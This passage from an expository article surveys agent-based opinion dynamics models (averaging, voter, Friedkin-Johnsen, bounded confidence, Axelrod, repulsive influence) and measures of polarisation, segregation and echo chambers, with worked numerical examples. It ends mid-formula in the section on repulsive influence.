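# Agent-based and network models of opinion polarisation in online environments

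## What is an opinion model, and what does it count as polarisation?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people change one another's opinions and how opinions end up distributed across the population. Sociologists, physicists, political scientists and computer scientists work on it, mostly with agent-based models, which simulate many individuals (agents) following stated rules to see what pattern the population forms. The first formal models of opinion change date from the 1950s and 1960s. Social media later raised the public question of whether platforms such as Facebook and Twitter (now X) split their users into opposing camps, and gave researchers a great deal of data on who follows whom. In *netseg*, a paper on software for measuring division in networks, Bal and Bojanowski (2026) counted roughly 8,000 English-language works from 2010 to 2026 with both "network" and "polarization" in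 the title or abstract.

Whether a model shows social media dividing people depends on its assumptions and on what its author counts as division.

### The parts of a model

Each agent represents a person and holds an opinion, which may change over time. *Models of Social Influence*, a review of the field by Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), uses "opinion" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean a belief, an attitude or a behaviour. An agent's opinion might therefore be the speed she thinks is right for a highway or the speed at which she drives there.

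Many models place opinions on a continuous scale, often from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral and the ends are the strongest views against and for. Others give agents a choice between separate options, such as yes and no, or a list of parties. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a long review from a physics perspective, also includes survey formats, such as the 0 to 10 scale of the European Social Survey. The choice of format limits how opinions can change. An agent at −0.4 who hears from an agent at 0.2 can settle somewhere in between, but an agent who supports one party and hears from a supporter of another must either switch or keep its current party.

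Agents influence one another through a network, in which the agents are nodes and the ties between them, also called edges, show who sees or hears whom. The simplest network joins everybody to everybody, which makes the mathematics easier but suits a small gathering better than an online platform. Modellers who want something closer to social media use networks in which a few hubs have very many ties and most members have few, or they copy the network from platform data. Ties can also have a direction. If Ana follows Ben on X, Ben's posts can reach Ana without hers reaching him.

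The update rule is the formula or procedure by which an agent changes its opinion after meeting the opinions of others. A very simple one, for an agent i who meets an agent j, is

new xᵢ = xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two opinions and μ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far agent i moves. With μ at 0.5, the agent at −0.4 who meets the agent at 0.2 moves to −0.1. (Rules that only ever average in this way tend to end in agreement, which is a problem for anybody who wants to explain division.)

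Finally, the schedule determines who updates when. Suppose two agents hold opposite views, +1 and −1, and each copies the other when it updates. If they take turns, the first to update adopts the other's view and they agree from then on. If they update at the same time, they swap opinions at every step and never agree. Starnini and colleagues warn that simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating can lead the same model to different outcomes. The schedule does not always matter, though. Flache and colleagues describe a comparison that varied how many agents meet at once in one well-known family of models, and the main results held.

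Opinion models are run on computers because the collective result often does not follow plainly from the rule. Suppose each agent adopts whichever of two opinions most of its contacts hold. If those contacts all lie in a small local patch of the network, the population can stop changing with one opinion dominant in some regions and the opposite opinion dominant in others, even though no agent is trying to divide it. Flache and colleagues' main reason for modelling is that many small interactions can add up to an outcome that is "unexpected and unintended" for the people involved. Surveys alone won't reveal the process, because even those that question the same people repeatedly seldom record whom those people talk to.

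The modeller Joshua Epstein argued for simulation with the slogan "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." But growing a pattern is not enough to explain it, because quite different rules can produce the same pattern. A simulation that ends in two camps shows that its rules are enough to produce two camps, but not whether people follow those rules. To find that out, researchers have to set the model's assumptions from data (calibration) and test its results against other data (validation). Flache and colleagues complained in 2017 that the field had plenty of models but very little calibration or validation.

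### Measuring polarisation and segregation

In most of these models, polarisation means the spread of opinions towards opposite ends of the scale. The usual measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance of agents' opinions from the mean opinion. On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance is 0 when everybody agrees and reaches its maximum of 1 when half the population sits at each end. It is one third when opinions are spread evenly along the scale, and Starnini and colleagues suggest this even spread as a dividing line between consensus and polarisation.

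Extremity is the average distance of opinions from neutral, or the mean of their absolute values. It can be high even when variance is zero. If a whole population drifts to +1, for example, its extremity is 1 and its variance is 0. Psychologists have long studied how discussion can push a group towards a stronger version of its initial view, which they call "group polarization". The term is confusing here because a group that ends up in full agreement at one extreme has zero polarisation when measured by variance.

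Variance can also be the same for very different distributions in the middle of its range. If half of a population is at −0.6 and half at +0.6, the variance is 0.36. It is also 0.36 if 64 per cent are at exactly 0 and 18 per cent are at each extreme (−1 and +1). Two equal blocs are a different political situation from a neutral majority with two small fringes. Extremity separates them here (0.6 against 0.36), and so can measures of bimodality, meaning how far a distribution has two humps. But Starnini and colleagues report no agreed way of ranking such intermediate cases. They also note that real survey distributions are rarely close to full consensus or maximum polarisation, so most real cases fall in the range where the measures can disagree.

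Neither variance nor extremity depends on who has ties to whom. For that researchers need measures that combine opinions with the network. One is disagreement across ties: for every tie, square the difference between the two opinions at its ends, then average over all the ties (some authors add the squares up and leave it at that). Another is segregation, the degree to which ties run within groups and not between them. Krackhardt and Stern proposed a simple index for it in 1988, the E-I index:

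E-I = (EL − IL) / (EL + IL)

EL (external links) is the number of ties between groups, and IL (internal links) is the number within them. The index is −1 when every tie is within a group, +1 when every tie is between groups, and 0 when the two kinds are equally common. The sign can be confusing because assortativity, another common measure, moves towards +1 when ties connect similar users. *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of Australian Twitter, reports both measures.

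A population's polarisation can differ widely from its segregation, as two example populations of ten people show. In the first, the moderates, five people hold opinion −0.2 and five hold +0.2, and each person has ties only to the four others who share her opinion. In the second, the extremists, five people hold −1 and five hold +1, and each person has ties to the four others who share her opinion and to four of the five people on the other side.

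| | Moderates | Extremists |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.04 | 1 |
| Extremity | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average squared disagreement per tie | 0 | 2 |
| Ties within groups | 20 | 20 |
| Ties between groups | 0 | 20 |
| E-I index | −1 | 0 |

Consider two populations, one of moderates and one of extremists, each split into two camps. The moderate camps hold nearly the same opinions but have no ties to each other. The extremist camps disagree as much as the opinion scale allows, yet half of the extremists' ties run between the camps. The moderates would therefore look like the more divided population to someone who had only contact lists, but the less divided one to someone who had only survey answers.

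Bal and Bojanowski remark that the literature sometimes conflates polarisation and segregation. Researchers often work from contacts alone, using "structural polarization" measures computed from the shape of the network. *DSP* (2025), which proposes one such measure, describes the usual procedure as building a network of friendships or endorsements and then splitting it into (typically) two communities, on the assumption that the network reflects opinions along a single ideological dimension. Applied to the moderates, this procedure would report severe polarisation when it had actually detected segregation.

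The spread of opinion and segregation can even move in opposite directions within one system. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, ran 991 simulations of societies of about a hundred agents played by language models, varying the mix of personalities. Societies with more varied personalities ended with a wider spread of opinion but less segregation than uniform societies, which mostly agreed. Simulations with language models are weak evidence about human personality, but these results are good evidence that a single polarisation score can mislead.

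The E-I index partly reflects group sizes. If the groups are "agents above 0" and "agents below 0", and nearly everybody ends up above 0, then nearly every tie falls within a group whatever anyone prefers. Bin Tareaf points this out and always interprets the index alongside the variance. Unequal groups cause a similar problem even when ties form entirely at random. If 90 per cent of a population belongs to one group and 10 per cent to the other, about 82 per cent of random ties will fall within groups, and the E-I index will be about −0.64. The remedy is to compare the observed value with the value in a random network. Bal and Bojanowski think the customary random network, which matches the real one only in its number of ties, is far too weak a baseline.

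Affective polarisation is warmth towards one's own political side minus warmth towards the other. Since the 1970s, political surveys have asked people to rate parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The thermometer gap is the difference between the two ratings, so somebody who gives her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Two people can agree on taxes and immigration and still have large gaps in favour of opposing parties. A model whose agents hold only an opinion on an issue does not represent feelings towards parties, so inferring rising hostility between real voters from rising variance in the simulation requires a further assumption.

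### Homophily, echo chambers and filter bubbles

An E-I index below the value expected by chance shows that ties form disproportionately within groups, but not why. The most obvious explanation is homophily, the tendency to form or keep ties with similar people. *Mechanisms and Attributes of Echo Chambers in Social Media* (2021) distinguishes status homophily, based on traits such as sex, ethnicity, religion or education, from value homophily, based on attitudes and beliefs. Flache and colleagues add that people can end up with similar contacts without seeking them out. Schools, neighbourhoods and workplaces bring similar people together, and people make friends there. Friends may also have become more alike after they met. A modeller has to decide which of these processes to include, and the final network may look the same whichever they choose.

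An echo chamber is a part of a network whose members mostly hold, and mostly meet, the same opinion. A network can be segregated without having echo chambers. For example, if two language communities on a platform never interact but each has the same mixture of left and right, people in both still hear opposing views every day. Starnini and colleagues therefore identify echo chambers by a strong correlation between each agent's opinion and the average opinion of that agent's contacts. Among the ten moderates, the two match exactly. Each extremist's contacts average 0 whichever side she is on, so by this test the extremists have no echo chambers, despite their disagreement.

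The phrase "filter bubble" comes from the internet activist Eli Pariser, who published *The Filter Bubble* in 2011. According to *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024), he argued that personalisation software, which picks search results and posts for each user, shows people what confirms their opinions at the expense of what challenges them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already written about echo chambers in 2001. He worried that people with a vast choice of company would choose people like themselves.

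In a filter bubble, an algorithm narrows what users see, whereas in the echo chambers that worried Sunstein, users narrow it themselves by choosing whom to associate with. If a platform dropped all ranking and showed users the newest posts from the accounts they follow, filter bubbles would disappear, but any echo chambers that users had built by following like-minded accounts would remain. The two are harder to separate on a real platform, because the algorithm learns from what users click and also suggests whom to follow. Sunstein included algorithms in his account in later work, and Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" for both ideas in their review.

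Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies of social media published up to the end of 2023. Of these, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Much of the disagreement followed from how the studies defined an echo chamber. Those that looked for homophily in platform data, such as retweet networks, tended to find echo chambers, while those that measured exposure across all media, usually by survey, tended not to. For example, a woman who retweets only one party's politicians but also reads a newspaper and watches the evening news would appear to be in an echo chamber in a study of retweets, but not in a survey of her media habits. In a later survey of the measures, *Ideological isolation in online social networks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also find no single accepted definition of an echo chamber.

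The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "echo chamber" differently, to mean a group whose members have learned to distrust outsiders and who may therefore hear the other side constantly but discount it. Hartmann and colleagues found almost no use of this idea in the studies they reviewed. Neither the E-I index nor a count of opposing posts in someone's feed would detect this kind of echo chamber.

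## Why do simple models of influence end in agreement?

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson analysed models in which any two people who interact each shift their opinion towards the other's by a fixed fraction of the difference between them. Nearly every version ended with the whole group in agreement, but studies of real American communities kept finding the public split into two camps. Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get two camps out of a model, and modellers of opinion still work on that question.

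The political scientist Robert Axelrod started from a similar puzzle in *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997). If people become more alike when they interact, he asked, "why do not all such differences eventually disappear?" Any model in which some differences last would answer Axelrod's question, but Abelson wanted a model that produces the split itself. According to *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022), these two questions inspired much of the modelling of the previous two decades.

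### Averaging

The social psychologist John French published the averaging model in 1956. He was after a measure of social power, meaning how far one person can move the opinion of a group. He stated the conditions for agreement without proof, and the mathematician Frank Harary later corrected and proved them. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot reached a more general version from a practical problem, in which several experts hold different probabilities for the same event and need a common one. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, give this history and the rule:

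xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is agent j's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on it. The weights are never negative and don't change over time. Each agent's weights, including the one on her own opinion, add up to 1, so her next opinion is a weighted average of the current opinions.

Ana, Ben and Cleo are connected in a line, so Ana and Cleo each hear only Ben, while Ben hears both of them. Each person gives equal weight to their own opinion and every opinion they hear. Ana's opinion starts at −1, Ben's at 1 and Cleo's at 0.

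| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.063 |

All three are heading for 1/7, or about 0.143.

An average never lies outside the values that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. This alone doesn't force agreement, but opinions also spread along the ties between people. Cleo never hears Ana, but Ben does, and after two rounds Cleo's opinion consists of 5/12 of her own starting opinion, 5/12 of Ben's and 1/6 of Ana's. The same calculation for Ana and Ben shows that everyone's opinion now contains at least 1/6 of each starting opinion. These three sixths are the same for everyone, so half of each person's opinion is shared and only the other half can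 differ. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions is therefore at most half of what it was, and it at least halves again every two rounds. In a larger connected network, opinions need more rounds to reach everyone and the shared part is smaller, but repeated averaging still shrinks the gap towards zero.

The starting opinions average 0, yet the group settles on 1/7, because Ben has two listeners and the others have one each. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate that Ben's social power in this network is 3/7, while Ana and Cleo have 2/7 each. The group settles on the plain average only under a stricter condition. In Abelson's version, where opinions change continuously instead of in rounds, the average stays constant if every two people influence each other equally strongly, as *Unique Nash equilibrium of a nonlinear model of opinion dynamics on networks* (2023) points out.

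A few arrangements don't lead to agreement. Two people who copy each other at the same moment keep swapping opinions, unless they give some weight to their own. A more interesting exception is a network in separate pieces. Suppose four people start at −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1, and the first two hear only each other, as do the last two. Each pair settles at its average, −0.6 or 0.6. The population is now in two camps, which is Abelson's outcome, although the variance has fallen from 0.52 to 0.36. Adding one tie between the two people in the middle eventually brings all four to 0, if everybody again gives equal weight to each opinion she hears.

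Agreement requires only that at least one person's opinion reaches everybody else, directly or through others, and that people keep some weight on their own opinions. Ties need not run both ways. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example with four people who start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1. The third ignores everybody, the others listen to her, and all four finish at 0.6. If two people with different opinions both ignore everybody else, agreement is impossible. Somebody who listens equally to both, and to herself, ends up halfway between them.

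The theorem also describes only the long run, and agreement may take a very long time. Starnini and colleagues tie the speed of agreement to the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. In a case as simple as Ana, Ben and Cleo's, this is the fraction of the disagreement that remains after each round, which for them is ½. If there are instead two large camps, each in full agreement internally, whose members put 99 per cent of their weight on their own camp and 1 per cent on the other, the gap between the camps shrinks to 0.98 of its size each round and takes about 34 rounds to halve. The model doesn't specify whether a round is an hour or a year, so a segregated population could follow the averaging rule exactly and still look divided for as long as anyone observed it.

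### Copying

Agents choosing between two options cannot average their opinions, so in the voter model a randomly chosen agent copies the opinion of a randomly chosen contact. Suppose 100 agents all have ties to one another and 30 of them favour "yes". At any step, a "yes" agent is as likely to copy a "no" agent as the reverse, so the share of "yes" stays at 30 per cent on average across runs. But a run can stop only when everybody agrees. To preserve the average, 30 per cent of runs must therefore end in unanimous "yes" and 70 per cent in unanimous "no".

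This model also ends in agreement, but by chance. Nothing pulls the population together, and the number of agents holding each opinion drifts at random until one opinion dies out. Starnini and colleagues report that when everybody has ties to everybody, the average time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the population. They also report that consensus is easy to prevent, becoming impossible when both sides have equal numbers of zealots, agents who never change their minds. How widely each opinion's share fluctuates then depends on the number of zealots, not the number of ordinary voters.

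### Friedkin and Johnsen's stubborn agents

Zealots never listen, while the people in the averaging model forget where they started. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen put forward a model in 1990 whose agents fall in between. Each has an innate opinion, which stays fixed, and an expressed opinion, which responds to other people. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, use the version that has become common in research on online networks:

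zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ) / (dᵢ + 1)

The zⱼ on the right are the opinions expressed in the current round, and the zᵢ on the left is agent i's expressed opinion in the next. The innate opinion sᵢ is what agent i would think without social influence. The weight wᵢⱼ is now the strength of the tie between i and j, which is non-negative and the same in both directions. Agent i's degree, dᵢ, is the sum of her tie weights. The 1 in the denominator is the weight on her innate opinion, so the rule is a weighted average of the expressed opinions and her innate opinion, which stays fixed.

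Because the weight on the innate opinion is fixed at 1, people with more contacts are less stubborn in this version of the model. An agent's innate opinion gets half of the total weight if she has one tie of weight 1, but only one per cent if she has 99 such ties. Friedkin and Johnsen's general model avoids this by giving each agent a separate number for her openness to influence.

The rule can also describe a choice. In *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012), each person pays a cost for straying from her innate opinion and a cost for differing from her contacts:

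(zᵢ − sᵢ)² + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

The opinion that makes this total smallest, while the others stay where they are, is exactly the one that the update rule produces.

Expressed opinions always settle down. To find where, note that at equilibrium the next opinion equals the current one. Multiplying the update rule by dᵢ + 1 and collecting terms gives, for each agent,

zᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ) = sᵢ

Your innate opinion equals your expressed opinion plus the total pull that separates you from your contacts. There is one such equation per agent, and matrices allow all of them to fit on one line. Let A be the table of tie weights and D the table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, with ties of weight 1, its rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Multiplying L by the list of opinions z yields, for each agent, the sum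 of weighted differences in the equation above. If I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, the equations become (L + I)z = s, and the equilibrium is

z* = (L + I)⁻¹ s

where s lists the innate opinions, z* lists the final expressed ones, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. The inverse always exists, because L has no negative eigenvalues and adding I lifts them all to at least 1.

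If Ana, Ben and Cleo keep their starting opinions of −1, 1 and 0 as innate opinions, they now settle at −0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. Their opinions are much closer but still differ, and the average is still 0. *Fast Evaluation for Relevant Quantities of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) sets out the general result for this version: each final opinion is a weighted average of all the innate opinions, and the total does not change.

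Two people show the effect of a tie most clearly. Let the innate opinions be +1 and −1 and let the tie have weight w. The two people are mirror images, so if one settles at z the other settles at −z, and the update rule for the first becomes

z = (1 − wz) / (w + 1), which gives z = 1 / (1 + 2w)

With no tie, w is 0 and the two people stay at +1 and −1. They settle at +1/3 and −1/3 when w = 1, and at +1/9 and −1/9 when w = 4. When w = 1, the first person's opinion moves from 1 to 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, alternating above and below 1/3 as it converges. The variance is z², so it falls from 1 without a tie to 1/9 when w = 1 and 1/81 when w = 4, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

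### What averaging cannot produce

Flache and colleagues point out in these models' favour that groups agree on many things, which people fail to notice because nobody argues about them. Averaging explains this agreement well. Friedkin and Johnsen's version also answers Axelrod's question of why differences persist, because they survive as long as people stay partly attached to their initial opinions. It has more evidence behind it than most opinion models, because researchers have tested it in experiments with small and medium-sized groups.

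It does much less for Abelson. The disagreement that survives is a shrunken copy of disagreement that the modeller put in at the start, as innate opinions, and where those came from lies outside the model. Chitra and Musco give the polarisation at equilibrium as

s̄ᵀ (L + I)⁻² s̄

where s̄ is the list of innate opinions with their average subtracted, and the ᵀ turns the list on its side so that the product is a single number. (They add up the squared distances from the mean where the variance would average them.) Without ties this number equals the spread of the innate opinions, and no set of ties can make it greater.

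Polarisation can still rise from one equilibrium to another if ties weaken. When the tie between the two opponents drops from 4 to 1, their opinions move out from ±1/9 to ±1/3. However weak the tie becomes, their opinions cannot move beyond ±1, where they would have been without each other's influence. Chitra and Musco use this effect in their study of a platform that reweights its users' ties.

One-way influence allows the variance of opinions to grow, but not their range. Michael Taylor's 1968 model added sources with fixed opinions, such as mass media, to Abelson's equations. For example, two broadcasters might be fixed at +1 and −1 while 98 other people start at 0, half listening only to the first broadcaster and half only to the second. The listeners drift to their broadcaster's opinion, and the variance rises from 0.02 to 1. Averaging alone has greatly increased polarisation, but both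 extremes were present from the start, and the modeller chose who listened to which broadcaster.

In an averaging model, nobody's opinion can become more extreme than the most extreme one present at the start, whether that is a starting opinion, an innate one or a broadcast. A group whose members all begin mildly in favour therefore cannot become strongly in favour, though psychologists have observed groups doing so. Two moderate camps also cannot drive each other to the ends of the scale. Flache and colleagues cite studies of college dormitories, international work teams and discussion experiments in which influence seems at times to have left people further apart than before. To reproduce that, a modeller has to change how people influence each other when they meet. Bounded confidence, where people ignore opinions too far from their own, can keep camps separate even in a connected network,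 and repulsive influence can push them past the range where they began.

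## What must be added before a population splits?

Flache and colleagues sort models of influence by how two connected people can affect each other. In assimilative models, such as French's and DeGroot's, the two always pull each other closer. In models with a similarity bias, they do so only if they are already similar enough, and otherwise neither changes. In models with repulsive influence, people who differ too much push each other further apart. A few explanations of division fall outside this scheme because their agents exchange arguments or approval instead of opinions, or give more weight to what they welcome hearing.

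Most of these models put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, so the maximum variance is 0.25, compared with 1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Ignoring distant opinions

The best-known similarity bias is bounded confidence, the assumption that people are influenced only by opinions within a set distance, ε, of their own. In 2000, Guillaume Deffuant and his co-workers published a version in which two randomly chosen agents meet at a time. If their opinions differ by no more than ε, each moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the gap, where μ is at most one half. Otherwise, neither moves.

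The other standard version comes from the philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause, and it resembles a committee more than a conversation. In every round all agents update at once, each adopting the average of every opinion within ε of her own, including her own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

The model still averages opinions, but the weights now depend on those opinions. Two people whose opinions differ by more than ε stop influencing each other.

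In this example, five agents in a fully connected network hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and each moves to the average of all opinions within a threshold of 0.25 from its own. The agents at 0 and 0.2 both move to 0.1, and those at 0.8 and 1 both move to 0.9. The agent at 0.5 stays there because the nearest opinions are 0.3 away. After one round there are three clusters 0.4 apart, which is more than the threshold, so no opinion changes again.

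With a threshold of 0.35 the middle agent hears a neighbour on each side, and the outcome is consensus after five rounds.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.5 | 0.767 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| 4 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.5 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

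C never moves, because the opinions she hears always balance, but she draws the two sides in until they can hear each other.

A group can also start as an unbroken chain, in which every agent hears her neighbours, and split later. In one example, six agents with a threshold of 0.2 start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The agents at the two ends hear only agents more moderate than themselves, so they move inwards. Over four rounds, the two middle agents also move slightly closer together, from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.42 and 0.58. The outermost agent on each side is then within 0.2 of the middle agent on that side. Each middle agent now averages four opinions, three of them from her own side, so the two move apart to 0.38 and 0.62. This gap is wider than 0.2, so the chain breaks, and the group settles with three agents at about 0.33 and three at about 0.67.

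Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), describe the same process in larger groups. Opinions cluster near the extremes, and these clusters attract people from the thinly populated stretches between them until the gap between two neighbouring opinions exceeds the threshold. The people on either side of that gap never influence each other again. In runs with 625 agents at random starting points, a threshold of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two camps and 0.25 produced consensus. As a rule of thumb, a threshold of ε produces about 1/(2ε) clusters, since each cluster draws in opinions within ε on either side.

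In the pairwise version, narrower thresholds also generally leave more and smaller clusters, but the outcome for a small group can be quite different. With the five agents' threshold again at 0.35 and μ at 0.5, three clusters form at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 if A meets B and D meets E before anybody meets C. If C meets a neighbour first, C joins that side and there are two clusters. The agents never reach consensus, which is the only outcome under simultaneous updating.

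Modellers usually justify the threshold by confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that fits existing beliefs. Some also cite the social judgement theory of the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland, in which people reject messages too far from their own position.

Bounded confidence explains why differences persist even when everybody can meet everybody, which was Axelrod's question. It is a weaker answer to Abelson's question, because a population can split and still become less polarised, as measured by variance. The variance of the five agents falls from 0.136 to 0.128 when they form three clusters, and that of the six agents falls from 0.117 to 0.028 when they form two.

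The clusters also depend on agents ignoring every opinion outside their threshold. In *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016) gave each of 1,000 agents a 0.001 chance of taking any given out-of-range opinion into account, or about one distant opinion per round. The clusters merged and the population reached consensus, even with narrow thresholds. This complicates applying the model to online platforms, where people occasionally come across views far from their own and may occasionally be persuaded. The clusters returned, losing some members and gaining others, when agents also had a one-in-ten chance per round of switching to a random opinion, as might happen when members of an organisation leave and strangers replace them. At a one-in-two chance, opinions were too random for clusters to form.

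### The threshold is not a dial

Hegselmann and Krause's simulations suggested that as people become more open-minded, a population passes from many opinions to two camps to agreement, and this holds on average over many random starts. Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, removed the randomness by tracking what share of an evenly spread population holds each opinion. At an open-mindedness threshold of 0.3, one central cluster formed. At 0.19, there were two large clusters with a small one between them. Between 0.174 and 0.152, the outcome switched irregularly between consensus and three clusters, and below that the three clusters returned. A population with a threshold of 0.16 might therefore agree when a more open-minded one, at 0.18, stayed divided. Small groups stranded between the centre and the outer clusters produced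 this consensus by slowly drawing everybody together.

In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) concedes that he and Krause "completely overlooked" this feature in 2002, and calls the transitions "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". In the most dramatic cases, a consensus breaks down when the threshold rises. Instead of sampling thresholds at regular steps, he calculated every threshold at which the process changes for a given set of starting opinions. He conjectured that this list is always finite, and Kurz (2025) proved it in *Equivalent bounded confidence processes*. For the five agents above, thresholds from 0.2 up to, but not including, 0.3 lead to the same three clusters, and thresholds of 0.3 or more lead to consensus. Further values on the list change only the route and the number of rounds.

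The calculation has to use exact fractions because ordinary computer arithmetic can get the answer wrong. Computers store numbers in binary, where 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 have endless expansions, so the stored values are slightly off. With a threshold of exactly 0.3, the middle of the five agents should hear both her neighbours, who are each 0.3 away, and exact arithmetic leads to consensus at 0.5 in six rounds. In standard double precision, 0.5 − 0.2 equals the stored value of 0.3, but 0.8 − 0.5 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. The middle agent therefore hears only the neighbour on her left and moves left, and the run ends with three agents at 0.23 and two at 0.9.

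Rounding alone produces that split. Such ties are likely whenever a modeller spaces agents evenly and picks a round threshold, both common choices. *Optimal Opinion Control* (2014), a study of how a campaign could best steer voters who follow this model, encountered the problem at a threshold of 0.2 and found no reliable solution except exact arithmetic. Lorenz noticed that one of his own diagrams had asymmetries that theory rules out. He attributed them to numerical error, but did not expect such errors to obscure his qualitative results.

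### A few confident extremists

So far all agents have had the same threshold. *How can extremism prevail?* (Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues, 2002) gives each agent its own threshold, called its uncertainty, and makes the agents at the two ends of the opinion scale much more certain than the rest.

Opinions in this model run from −1 to 1. An agent with opinion x and uncertainty u covers the segment from x − u to x + u. When agent i meets agent j, h is the length over which their two segments overlap, and agent i has an effect only if h is greater than uᵢ:

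new xⱼ = xⱼ + μ(h/uᵢ − 1)(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Agent j's uncertainty moves towards agent i's in the same way. Suppose an extremist at 1 has an uncertainty of 0.1 and a moderate at 0 has an uncertainty of 1.4. The extremist's segment, from 0.9 to 1.1, lies inside the moderate's, so the overlap h is 0.2. For the extremist's influence on the moderate, h/u − 1 is 0.2/0.1 − 1 = 1, the maximum. In the other direction, h is smaller than the moderate's uncertainty of 1.4, so the extremist doesn't move.

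The outcome depends mostly on how uncertain the moderates are. In a run with 200 agents where the moderates' uncertainty was 0.4, 96 per cent of them did not become extreme, although a fifth of the population was extreme from the start. When their uncertainty was 1.2 and a quarter of the population was extreme, 43 per cent of the moderates moved to the positive end and 56 per cent to the negative. When it was 1.4 and a tenth of the population was extreme, 98 per cent of the moderates moved to the negative end, even though both ends started with the same number of extremists. In another run with the same settings but a different random draw, all but one of the moderates ended at the centre.

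The one-sided outcome surprised Deffuant and colleagues. It begins when the moderates converge near the centre and grow more certain as they do. If their cluster happens to form slightly to one side, only the extremists on that side can still influence it. They pull individual moderates out of the cluster, and these moderates then return and draw the rest a little further towards that extreme each time. This drift would show up in a measure of extremity but not in the variance.

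With fixed uncertainties, the ordinary bounded confidence model can also move a population to one extreme, but it splits moderates between the two extremes only in a narrow band of settings. Flache and colleagues report later work by Hegselmann and Krause in which a stronger signal from a charismatic leader or radical group sometimes won fewer converts. The people who heard the signal moved so quickly that they left the confidence range of those who hadn't, and the majority stayed moderate.

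None of this produces opinions more extreme than those the population starts with. Some agents must already be at the end of the scale, and the model explains only how others follow them.

### Axelrod's cultures

Axelrod's 1997 model applies the similarity bias to culture, which it represents as a list of features such as language, religion or style of dress. Each agent occupies a place on a grid and has one of several possible traits for each feature. The chance that an agent interacts with a neighbour equals the share of features on which they have the same trait, so neighbours with no traits in common never interact. If they interact, the agent copies the neighbour's trait on one feature where they differ. Two neighbours who match on two features out of five have a 40 per cent chance of interacting, which rises to 60 per cent once one copies a trait from the other.

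Two isolated agents who share at least one trait would end up identical. On a grid, however, copying one neighbour may overwrite the last trait an agent shared with another. The usual result is a set of regions that are uniform inside and differ from each neighbouring region on every feature. Adding features reduces the number of regions because agents are more likely to share a trait by chance, while adding possible traits per feature increases it.

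Homophily differs from refusing to be persuaded by distant views, but it also cuts off influence between agents. This cut-off is again fragile. When Klemm and colleagues let traits change at random with a small probability, the changes recreated common ground between regions, and influence spread across the borders until most diversity had gone. At an intermediate rate, random change can sustain diversity by creating differences as fast as copying removes them. Other researchers restored the regions by letting agents drop ties to neighbours unlike themselves, or by having them respond to the local majority instead of to one neighbour at a time.

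Axelrod's model explains why differences persist, but it cannot represent growing hostility or extremity. Two traits are either the same or different, so two regions that already differ on a feature cannot move further apart on it.

### Pushing away

Repulsive influence is the only one of the three classes in which opinions can leave their initial range. Flache and colleagues illustrate it with a rule whose pull weakens with distance and turns into a push:

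new xᵢ = xᵢ + μ(1 − 2|xⱼ − xᵢ|)(xⱼ − xᵢ)

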